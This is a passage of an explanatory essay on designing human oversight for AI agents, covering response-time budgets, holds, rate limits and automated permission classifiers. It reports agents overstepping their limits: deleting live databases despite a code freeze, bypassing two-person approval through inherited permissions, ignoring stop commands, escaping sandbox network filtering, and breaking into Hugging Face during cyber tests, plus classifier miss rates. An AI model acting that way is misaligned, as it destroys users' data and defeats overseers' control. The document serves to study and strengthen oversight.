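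The plan might take 200 tool calls, the subtask 30 and the installation one, but the library may stay in the shop's code for years after the plan has ended. Nesting therefore sorts decisions by how long the agent spends carrying them out, which is a poor guide to how long their effects last. None of an option's three parts specifies consequence time, which depends on the environment in the formal model. An action is irreversible in that model if nothing the agent can do afterwards leads back to an equivalent state.

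The framework also shows why a list of tool calls does not reveal the plan. While an agent follows an option of several steps, its next action depends on both the current state and the option. An agent that opens the shop's payment code may be about to fix a rounding error or replace the payment company, and its first ten file reads could be the same in both cases. A designer who wants to count decisions by kind therefore needs a log that records which subtask and plan each call belongs to. A language model's work isn't already divided into options, so the agent usually has to supply these labels itself, and it can get them wrong.

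### Why speed is a poor guide to importance

Measurements of agents at work provide little evidence that agents make minor decisions quickly and major ones slowly. If they did, oversight would be simpler, because a designer could let the fast decisions pass and send the slow ones to a person.

Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with two families of smaller open models on five sets of test tasks. Most combinations of model and task set averaged between 12 and 62 rounds of tool use per task. Some of the slowest tool calls handed work to a second agent. These calls took about a minute on software tasks and averaged between 5 and 15 minutes on general research questions. A 15-minute call may contain only web searches and change nothing, while an edit to the shop's refund rules takes seconds.

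The tool's name is no better a guide. In one set of tasks, more than half of tool calls went through the shell, the program that runs typed commands. The shell can list a folder, run tests, install a library or delete a database, so the inventory needs several rows for it.

The frequency of an agent's actions can also be a misleading guide to their consequences. One model in the same study made 2,757 attempts to edit files across a set of data tasks, and 95% failed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite case, a run in a simulated company in which only two of 98 actions changed anything outside the agent. Asked to get information from a colleague named Alex Turner, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and then sent the question to somebody else. It spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

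An agent may also make important choices well before it acts on them. In Yuan and colleagues' software tasks, agents mostly read files in the first quarter of a run and mostly edited files and ran commands in the last. Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs of six systems back to the earliest fault, usually a wrong decision or an invented fact. In the median run, this fault occurred 18% of the way through. The visible failure typically followed two thirds of a run later. Together these results suggest that agents make many of the choices that ruin a run while they are still mostly reading and look harmless. However, the two studies cover different agents and tasks, and Wang and colleagues used Claude to trace the faults.

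Their results are also relevant to the fourth entry in the inventory. Restoring the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Undoing a bad plan therefore means changing the plan as well as the files it produced.

Dividing decisions into planning and execution is sensible, but it can put slow choices among the details that people leave to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to list the meaningful decisions in each of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, which is close to an automated inventory, and to attribute each decision to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, which covered what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. They made only about 20%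 of the execution decisions, which covered which files to change, which commands to run and what code to write. But execution also included the choice of programming language, a slow choice that can shape a project for years.

### What deployed agents do

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which used two sources of data. The first was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the interface that other companies use to build on Claude. These calls come from thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't reliably link them into sessions, so it had Claude classify each call separately. The second was Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions, but almost all the work is software development.

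The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. Some turns ended early because the user stopped Claude, which experienced users do more often than new ones. The 99.9th percentile, the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that it fell partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and partly because people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

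Claude judged 0.8% of the sampled tool calls, about 8,000, to be irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer. If every call carried the same independent risk, a run of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible action. The share of runs affected is probably lower, because irreversible actions are likely to cluster in certain runs. An agent that answers customers sends many emails, while an agent that edits code may send none.

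The 0.8% figure is rough because Anthropic could not read the underlying conversations, for privacy reasons, and some calls came from tests or simulations. Sampling by tool call also gives extra weight to long coding jobs with many small edits, which are usually easy to reverse. For an inventory, the main weakness is that Claude judged each call in isolation. On the day an agent installs a library, removing it takes one command, so the call probably counts as reversible. The figure is therefore likely to miss choices that become final only as other work builds on them.

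In newer data, too, most runs are short and a few are very long. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which draws on Claude Code records from companies that use Jellyfish's analytics software, reports a median turn of one minute, a 99th percentile of 27 minutes and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes for spring 2026. Its method adds a minute to every turn, which makes one minute the shortest possible length, and includes time when the agent was idle. One agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for automated checks to finish, so a long turn may contain few decisions.

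Counts of actions avoid that problem. In the sessions Anthropic analysed for its June study, each user prompt set off about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. The average was about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026), which analyses records from several AI services, reports a median of 10 tool calls for a whole coding session. Most sessions are therefore short enough for a person to read through, but the occasional one with several hundred calls is too long.

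Outside coding, many organisations have let their agents take only a few steps on their own. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 who answered the question, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. The answers date from July to October 2025, and many respondents came from the researchers' own professional networks. Pan and colleagues warn against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

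Limiting an agent to ten steps does not limit the consequences, since PocketOS lost its database in one step. The teams in the survey often restricted what each step could do as well. Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed gave the agent a predefined sequence of tasks, and one let its agent write reports about faults in live systems but not change those systems. Another team's agent prepares insurance approvals for medical treatment, and its mistakes are discovered only later, through financial losses or delays for patients. The inventory should include how long mistakes take to discover, because unnoticed harm keeps growing.

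### An inventory for the online shop

The table below applies the five entries to the bicycle-parts shop. All the times and counts are invented.

| Decision | Time to decide | How often | How long effects last | When it becomes hard to undo | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 2 seconds | 300 a day | Until the task ends | Never | The agent's understanding of the code |
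| Run a shell command on a test copy | 5 seconds | 120 a day | Minutes to hours | Rarely, since the agent can make a new copy | The next few edits |
| Delete production data | 5 seconds | Twice a month | Months or years | At once, unless a separate backup exists | Orders, refunds and accounts |
| Release a new version | 10 seconds | 3 a day | Hours to days | After about an hour, once new orders rely on it | The live shop and later releases |
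| Email 20,000 customers | 15 seconds | Once a week | Weeks | Within a minute of sending | What customers expect from the shop |
| Choose a software dependency | 20 seconds | Once a month | Years | The next day, when about 50 files use it | All later code that calls it |

Every decision takes 20 seconds or less, but the effects last from minutes to years. The three rarest decisions have the longest effects, although this won't hold for every business. For example, an agent that answers a company's customers might send 500 emails a day, and the company can't take any of them back.

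Several entries depend more on the shop's setup than on the agent. With a daily backup that the agent cannot reach, the shop loses at most a day of orders to a mistaken deletion. If the agent's password also opens the backup, the loss may be permanent. A release is easy to reverse until the new version starts saving orders in a form that the old version can't read. An email offering a discount is a commitment, and the shop can apologise in a second email but can't stop customers from expecting the discount.

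To find the rows, the designer should start by listing everything the agent's passwords and permissions allow it to do. A list of intended duties would have been little help at PocketOS, where the agent had been assigned a routine task. The designer can then use logs from trial runs to count how often each decision occurs. For the last column, the designer can take a finished piece of work and ask which earlier choice would have forced the most rework if it had gone the other way.

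The entries will also change as agents improve. A company that chose the wrong programming language used to be stuck with it, but Sumner had agents translate all of Bun. If agents can replace a dependency in an afternoon, choosing one has a shorter consequence time than it once did. Faster agents don't make it easier to recover deleted orders or recall an email, so a designer who has to choose should give more attention to decisions about data and people than to those about code.

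Some decisions never appear in the log as separate actions. The owner who asked for gift cards did not say whether they should expire, so the agent sets them to expire after a year, in one line of an ordinary file edit. The shop can change that line at any time, but it has already sold cards that expire after a year. The inventory needs a separate row for terms of sale, even though the agent has no tool with that name.

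## Working out which decisions a person has time to review

The inventory lists a review window for each decision, and a supervisor can review the decision only if they respond within that window. The designer has to measure how quickly the supervisor responds, compare that time with the window in every row, and check that one person can handle the resulting reviews.

### The response-time budget

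The response time is the sum of four stages:

response time = noticing + understanding + deciding + stopping

| Stage | Starts when | Ends when | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The problem first shows in a log, alert or message | The supervisor begins to look into it | Plant a harmless fault during ordinary work, without warning |
| Understanding | The supervisor begins to look into it | The supervisor can say correctly what the agent did and what it affects | Ask for an explanation and compare it with the planted fault |
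| Deciding | The supervisor has the explanation | The supervisor orders a stop or lets the agent carry on | Time the order, including any call to a colleague whose permission the supervisor needs |
| Stopping | The supervisor gives the order | The agent's last action has ended | Give the order during a real run and look for later actions in the log |

The time a supervisor takes to notice a problem varies most with circumstances. A supervisor who checks once an hour will take 30 minutes on average, and up to 60, to see a problem that starts at a random moment. An alert removes most of that delay, but only if someone is there to receive it. A person who answers within a minute at 3 p.m. may take eight hours at 11 p.m., so the designer needs separate figures for nights, weekends and days when the supervisor is also supervising other agents.

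Typical figures are too optimistic for the comparison. If harm can follow within five minutes, a supervisor with a median response time of four minutes may still be too late a third of the time. It is safer to compare the shortest plausible time to harm with a slow response measured under a real workload. The designer should also time drills from start to finish. Adding the typical times for the four stages tends to understate the total, because a delay at any one stage slows the whole response, while adding the four worst times overstates it.

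An incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026 shows that stopping an agent can take much longer than noticing a problem. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an agent in training found a gap in the network filtering around its sandbox, the sealed environment in which it ran, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. Noticing the problem took only 15 minutes of the total of roughly 2 hours 40 minutes, so a faster alarm would have made little difference.

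A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had set targets for the stages before the stop. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging concerning activity. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This limit covers both understanding the alert and deciding what to do, because a team that is still unsure after 30 minutes is expected to pause the activity anyway. The September alert came promptly, but if it was one of the most serious, the run continued for about two hours longer than the target allowed.

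OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The 35 seconds exclude the time people take to notice the problem, understand it and make the decision. If the alert and the decision to pause each took the full 30 minutes, the whole process would take just over an hour, and the stop itself would be about 1% of that. The stop still has to be reliable, as the September failure showed, and OpenAI designed the system to cut off model output even if Control Room itself goes down.

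Noticing can also take days. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) reconstructs an earlier incident in which OpenAI agents taking cybersecurity tests broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The break-in lasted from 10 to 13 July 2026. OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring had picked up port scanning, a search for ways into other machines on a network. That was early enough to act before the break-in, but the response then failed because nobody stopped the evaluation.

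### Response times in cars and nuclear plants

Researchers have often timed drivers as they take back control from an automated car. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, put 26 people in a simulator that drove itself along a motorway at 70 miles an hour. It occasionally asked them to take over when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.5 seconds when drivers had been watching the road and about 6 seconds when they had been reading a magazine. Individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. Gold and colleagues (2013), in *Take Over!*, gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Drivers with the shorter warning reacted sooner but handled the situation less well.

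Drivers' response times don't transfer directly to people supervising AI agents, because a driver can see the road and already knows how to steer, while a supervisor may have to reconstruct an hour of the agent's work from text. The same general patterns probably apply, though: people who are busy with something else respond more slowly, the slowest take several times as long as the typical person, and hurrying makes responses worse. A supervisor who approves a request in ten seconds because the agent is waiting may not have understood it.

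Nuclear safety rules require plants to be designed for slow operator responses. Under Germany's 30-minute rule, for example, a plant's automatic systems must be able to keep it safe for the first half hour after an accident begins, and the safety analysis may not rely on anything the operators do in that time. Operators can act sooner if they see what is wrong. The half hour allows for diagnosis under stress and is a poor guide to how fast a good operator usually is. Rules elsewhere allow other periods, depending on the accident and on where the operator has to go.

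Reading an agent's log is more like diagnosing a reactor from its instruments than taking over a steering wheel. But reactor operators are trained, sit in the control room and have written procedures for many faults, whereas an agent's supervisor may have none of these advantages. Assuming that a supervisor needs half an hour to respond to an unfamiliar fault would not be pessimistic. The number is less useful than the method, in which a designer chooses a period during which the system must stay safe without human help, then checks each decision against it. Regulators have not set such a period for agents. In the European Union, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents as of early 2026, so a company has to measure how long its own people take.

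### The sorting rule

The designer can now ask up to four questions about each row of the inventory:

1. Does the response time fit inside the review window? If so, the supervisor can monitor the decision and interrupt.
2. Will the effect still be cheap to undo at the next scheduled review? If so, the supervisor can review it afterwards.
3. If the answer to both questions is no, can the work wait? If so, the agent should hold the action until someone approves it.
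4. If the work can't wait, can a standing rule keep the action within acceptable limits? If not, the designer should not delegate the decision to the agent.

An effect that stays easy to undo for a week has a very long window, so it passes the first question as well. Reviewing it afterwards is usually better than monitoring, because nobody has to watch. The exception is a decision that the agent quickly builds other work on, because it gets harder to undo every hour.

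Before treating an action as easy to undo, a designer should undo it at least once, on a copy, and check that this works for everyone the action affects. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Google's coding agent Antigravity deleted a user's entire drive partition while clearing one project's temporary files. Deleted files normally go to the recycle bin, but this command bypassed it, and attempts at recovery largely failed. In another case, an agent trying out a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list, and when its user asked it to reverse this, it reported that it couldn't restore the person's place.

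Whether the work can wait is partly a matter of money. A hold is worth its cost when

p × q × L > C

where p is the chance that the action is a mistake, q is the chance that the reviewer catches it, L is the loss it would cause and C is the cost of the review and the wait. Suppose one deletion in 200 is wrong, a wrong one costs $40,000 and the reviewer catches 80% of them. The hold then saves $160 on average, which easily justifies five minutes of reading and an hour's delay on work that nobody needs today. The calculation is less helpful for a loss that would close the business, which can justify a hold even if the average saving looks small.

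When reviewers approve by reflex, q in the formula falls towards zero. The value of the hold falls with it, but the delay does as much harm as before.

### Whether the supervisor can keep up

The sorting rule applies to each decision separately, but the same person may have to review all of them. Suppose an agent makes 2,000 tool calls a day. Reading each for 30 seconds would take 16.7 hours, roughly a full working day for two people. If the supervisor instead holds only the irreversible calls for review, and these make up 0.8% of the total, as in Anthropic's sample, then reviewing the 16 held calls for five minutes each would take 80 minutes a day.

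An agent that writes to customers will have much more than 0.8% of its calls held for review. At 5%, the supervisor would have 100 holds and more than eight hours of reviewing. The calculation also assumes that software can pick out the right 16 calls. If it catches all 16 but also stops 5% of the harmless calls, it adds 99 holds, and the resulting 115 reviews take 9.6 hours at five minutes each. The supervisor would dismiss most false alarms faster than that, but would also learn that a hold is usually a false alarm.

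A reviewer with time left at the end of the day can still be too slow, because requests arrive in clusters. Queueing theory gives the average wait before a review begins as

wait = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where s is the average length of a review and ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up. The formula assumes one reviewer who is always available, requests that arrive at random and reviews whose lengths vary widely (following an exponential distribution). With 16 five-minute reviews in an eight-hour day, ρ is one sixth and the average wait is one minute. With 80 reviews, ρ is five sixths and the wait is 25 minutes, although the reviewer still has 80 minutes free. Five times as many reviews make the wait 25 times as long.

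A delay in reviewing a held action only adds idle time, but a delay in reviewing an alert about a monitored action uses up the review window, because an alert that sits in a queue for 25 minutes has gone unnoticed for that long. A supervisor who handles both should therefore take alerts first, and the designer should include time in the queue when measuring the time to notice.

### The rule applied to a coding agent

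Suppose drills at the bicycle-parts shop show a daytime response time of 220 seconds: 60 to notice an alert, 120 to understand it, 30 to decide and 10 for the stop to take effect. If the agent makes a tool call every five seconds, it makes 44 calls in that time. The windows below come from the shop's inventory, with one new row for an emergency at night.

| Decision | When it becomes hard to undo | Does the response fit? | Form of oversight |
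|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Never | Yes | Review afterwards, if at all |
| Run a shell command on a test copy | Rarely | Yes | Review afterwards |
| Release a new version | After about an hour | Yes, in working hours | Monitor |
| Choose a software dependency | The next day | Yes, if the supervisor hears of it the same day | Monitor, with a same-day alert |
| Email 20,000 customers | Within a minute of sending | No | Hold |
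| Delete production data | At once, unless a separate backup exists | No | Hold |
| Repair a failed checkout at night | At once, if the repair changes stored orders | No | Standing rule |

The 220-second figure applies to an alert about something visibly broken. Judging a software dependency might take an hour of reading, which still fits easily into a day. Relying on monitoring for releases is safe only while someone is at work. If the agent releases a version at eleven at night and the supervisor sees the alert at seven, the window will have closed seven hours earlier, so the agent should hold its releases overnight.

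A checkout that fails at three in the morning is harder, because the shop loses orders every hour it waits for a person. The owner could let the agent restore the previous version of the shop, which is easy to reverse, and have the software block any change to stored orders. If restoring the old version doesn't help, the shop stays closed until someone wakes up.

Some releases have no veto window. If a new version converts every stored order to a new format as soon as it starts, the old version can no longer read the orders, and going back would mean repairing them one by one. The shop could hold every release of this kind. It could also release in stages. For the first ten minutes, the new version would serve one shopper in ten and convert only those shoppers' orders. It would then take over the rest of the shop unless the supervisor cancelled. This would give the supervisor a veto window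 of 600 seconds for nine tenths of the orders.

The supervisor needs 220 of the 600 seconds, so a fault has to show within the first 380, which may not happen at a small shop. If the shop takes 60 orders an hour, the new version will get about 0.6 orders on average in 380 seconds, and has a 53% chance of getting none. The supervisor could then watch attentively for the whole window and see nothing wrong. The shop could lengthen the first stage or send a larger share of shoppers to the new version, but the simplest remedy is to have software place test orders as soon as the release begins.

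Staging also works for the email. The agent sends it to 200 customers, waits ten minutes and then sends it to the other 19,800. A wrong price will still annoy the first 200, but the supervisor has time to spot the error before it reaches everyone else.

The other way to make a decision fit is to shorten the response, and the designer can use the breakdown into stages to see where to save time. Cutting the stop from 10 seconds to 1 would save only 4% of the total, while an alert that halves the time needed to understand it, by showing what changed, would save 27%.

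### Incidents in which nobody had time

Incident records give some idea of how often people have too little time to intervene. Wang and colleagues selected 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures, keeping those in which the failure arose between an AI agent and the people who used or encountered it. They defined agents broadly enough to include chatbots and voice assistants, and sorted the failures into 12 overlapping types. In 60 of the 695 incidents, the failure was visible but nobody had a meaningful opportunity to stop the action before it took effect.

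Of those 60 incidents, 54 involved high autonomy, meaning that the agent took the lead and the user only delegated the task, approved proposals or observed. The collection contains 242 high-autonomy incidents, so 22% of them left no time to intervene, compared with about 1% (6 of 453) at low autonomy. A higher share at high autonomy is to be expected, but Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion from the sizes of these counts, because the counts cover only what journalists and others reported. Dramatic failures are more likely to reach a database than ones that a supervisor caught in time. The high-autonomy cases are also mostly recent, so the comparison is partly between newer and older systems.

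In some of the 60 cases the agent was too fast. PocketOS lost its database and backups in nine seconds, and a supervisor who took 220 seconds to respond would have been more than three minutes late. In others the action took effect before anyone could see it. At a financial services firm, someone got an agent to export 45,000 customer records by phrasing the request as routine administration. A faster reviewer would not have helped, because the system logged the export only after the data had left. Both actions could have waited for approval, so the sorting rule would have held them.

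Wang and colleagues also found 42 incidents in which an attempt to stop or take over from the agent failed. A director of alignment at Meta, whose job is making AI systems behave as intended, watched an agent built on the software OpenClaw begin to delete her email. She saw the problem, understood it and sent repeated stop commands from her phone, but the agent carried on. It had permanently deleted more than 200 emails by the time she reached her computer and ended the program there. Timing the stop only from a desk would not have revealed this problem, so the drill should use the device that the supervisor will be carrying.

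A hold can fail when it is only an instruction to the agent, as an incident with Replit's coding agent showed in July 2025. A founder at another company was using the agent and had declared a freeze on all changes. The agent deleted his live database anyway, and he found out only afterward. The sorting rule clearly puts this action on hold, because it was destructive and any change can wait during a freeze. The founder had in effect ordered that hold, but no separate mechanism made the agent wait.

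Even a hold that software enforces can fail if the agent acts with a person's permissions. In December 2025 an engineer at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, assigned the company's coding agent, Kiro, to fix a bug. Changes to live systems normally needed approval from two people, but the agent inherited the engineer's elevated permissions, which let it bypass that requirement. It decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, and a service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. For a hold to work, the agent needs a separate account that cannot approve its own requests.

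## Governing fast actions with rules set in advance

Having a person approve every action, instead of using the sorting rule, may not stop dangerous ones. Claude Code worked roughly this way by default until August 2026, asking the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic then began to replace those prompts with an automated check, after an experiment in which people approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

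### What people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

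The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six that the check allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's catch rate stayed level. Approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them, probably explains much of the decline. Some of the decline may instead occur because testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

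Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers were not working on their own code, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted, and people are probably more careful when they have something to lose. The experiment also measured only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the check would have blocked harmless ones. But someone working on their own code would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the check, and ownership alone seems unlikely to make that much difference.

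In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts and 39% of the plans it presents for approval. This doesn't prove that they review plans better than commands, because most commands are harmless, so 3% may be about right, and a user can reject a plan out of taste while missing an error in it. Many users also avoid the prompts, which is a clearer sign of trouble. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

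Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that permitted this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, about the level of deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check.

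This comparison is flawed because it covers only flagged sessions. Suppose each setting causes six serious harms in every 10,000 sessions, but the safety system flags 95 of the manual sessions and 250 of the automated ones. The shares of flagged sessions with serious harm would then be 6.3% and 2.4%, although neither setting was safer. Users also chose their own setting, and some may have kept manual approval because their work was riskier.

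### Limits that need no judgement

Some standing rules work without a person or model evaluating whether a particular action is wise. The most basic is a restricted permission. If the agent's account at the bicycle-parts shop can read customer records but not delete them, the agent can't delete them however it interprets a request. The restriction applies immediately, even when no one is on duty. But permissions are coarse, so an agent that has to remove one duplicate order usually needs permission to remove any order.

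Many developers already set limits before they delegate work. Dhanorkar and colleagues call this "a priori control", and their examples include forbidding an agent to use particular code libraries. Software can enforce such a limit by letting the agent install libraries only from an approved list.

A sandbox lets the agent do almost anything, but only on a copy or behind a barrier. This suits exploratory work, where nobody can list the necessary actions in advance. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, sandboxes are safe, but they take a lot of upkeep because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs network access weakens the isolation. The OpenAI agent that got online in September found this kind of gap in its isolation.

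Spending and rate limits cap the damage from actions that the agent has to be able to take. The largest possible loss before a person steps in is

actions allowed per hour × largest loss per action × response time in hours

Suppose the shop's agent may refund up to $50 at a time, and nobody looks at the refunds for eight hours overnight. An agent that makes a tool call every five seconds could issue 5,760 refunds and lose $288,000. A limit of ten refunds an hour reduces the worst case to $4,000, and the owner can lower it further with a nightly total. Such a limit works whatever the cause of the fault, even one nobody has thought of, but it does not protect against a single disastrous action, such as the deletion at PocketOS. A limit can also trigger a human review before it stops the work. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes that the software coordinating an agent's work should request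 a manual review when costs build up or behaviour looks unusual.

Undo and delayed execution allow more time for review. Deleted records can go to a holding area for 30 days, and emails can wait in an outbox for ten minutes. The agent carries on as if the action had happened, so the delay does little to slow its work. The holding area needs its own password, as a backup does. A delay helps only if a person or an automated test checks the waiting action. Some actions, such as answering a customer in a live chat, lose their value if they wait.

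### An automated check on each call

Permissions and limits can't separate a sensible deletion from a foolish one when the agent is allowed to do both. Anthropic's automated check tries to do so before an action runs. Tools that only read or search skip the check, as do edits to files inside the project, since the user can review and reverse those edits later. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier, a model whose only task is to decide whether to allow them.

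The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter first decides whether to block an action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the model reconsiders the action, reasoning before it decides. In a test on 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees, the filter alone would have stopped 8.5% of harmless calls, and the two stages together stopped 0.4%. At those rates, an agent that makes 2,000 calls a day would trigger about 170 false alarms with the filter alone and eight with both stages.

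The second stage also lets through a larger share of dangerous actions. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the full check missed 17% of them, or about nine. The filter alone would have missed 6.6%. With so few cases, the true rate for the full check could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. These cases were harder than the clearly dangerous commands in the August experiment because the agent was trying to help and its actions looked like reasonable steps towards the user's goal.

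When the check blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually looks for a safer route, so a false alarm means one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user decides. The user can't approve a few actions this way, such as sending code or passwords to an outside service, and has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

### When a rule hands the decision back

A person may approve the doubtful cases that a system passes to them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. One group was asked to approve each action. For another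 group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. Participants in the third group wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model passes on doubtful actions | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions stopped | 60% | 54% | 40% |
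| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The model detected all seven unrequested actions and referred them to people, who approved 46% of them. The users' own rules did even worse, mainly because participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision until the action came up. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 at the time. The assistant asked 56 times about an unrequested action that the participant had earlier said it should never take, and participants approved 24 of these.

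Yan's participants had nothing real at stake, and the four categories were so broad that "never" rules also blocked 11 necessary actions. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only statistically reliable difference was between participants who set their own rules and those who were asked to approve every action. The latter group stopped 60% of the unrequested actions, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. Having only 18 prompts, written in plain language, may have helped them, but the two studies differ too much for a direct comparison.

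An "ask" rule is a hold and has the same drawbacks, so it belongs only where the sorting rule requires a hold. Yan suggests other options, such as a veto window for reversible actions or a narrower rule based on past approvals. For example, a user who keeps approving messages to the same colleague could allow those messages in advance and still be asked about new recipients.

### Pauses and limits in electronic markets

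Financial exchanges have governed fast machines with standing rules for years. On 6 May 2010, US markets plunged and rebounded within minutes, and staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) later published a joint report. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a CFTC commissioner's statement on the report, describes how one firm used a trading program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 index of large US companies, when buyers were already scarce. The contracts were worth over $4 billion.

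At 2:45:28 p.m., the futures exchange's software automatically stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade publication's summary of the regulators' report, says that selling pressure then eased, buying interest grew, and prices stabilised and began to recover. The original seller's program kept selling until 2:51, so the recovery didn't depend on the program stopping.

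FIA, the futures industry's association, explains that the exchange built the pause to break chains of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once a price falls to a set level. Each sale lowers the price and can trigger the next one. During the five-second pause, traders can submit new orders. The pause doesn't depend on anyone diagnosing the crash, which would take a person far longer.

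CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with the recovery that day. The timing fits, but a single event can't show that prices would have kept falling without it. The recovery was also incomplete, because the number of orders waiting in the market stayed well below normal. The pause covered only futures, and a second shortage of buyers hit individual shares from about 2:45. In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule for shares. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes it as a five-minute halt whenever a share's price moves 10% within five minutes.

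The current version is more selective. Software calculates a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies. A share averaging $25 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If the best offer to buy reaches the top of the band, or the best offer to sell reaches the bottom, traders have 15 seconds to fill or withdraw it before a five-minute pause begins. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) records 97,195 of these 15-second periods and 10,763 pauses in 2025. That is about one pause for every nine periods, so the short automatic delay resolved most cases without a longer stop.

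Knight Capital, a large US broker, had trading limits but relied on people to enforce them. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician copied new trading software to only seven of the firm's eight servers. On 1 August 2012, orders reaching the eighth server activated an old function that no longer counted the shares it had traded. In about 45 minutes, the function turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

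The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. Knight's monitoring tool raised no alerts and did not display the limits, so someone had to watch it, know the limit and notice that the account had passed it. The tool also fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short, so at the average pace the account would have passed $2 million in about a second.

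Between 8:01 and 9:30, when the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that pointed to the fault, but staff generally did not read messages of that type. Once trading began, they looked for the cause while the system was still sending orders, and they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers fail like the eighth. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect. An automatic limit on the firm's total position would have stopped the orders before anyone understood the fault, and an SEC rule already required one. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under that rule.

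### Writing the rule is a slow choice

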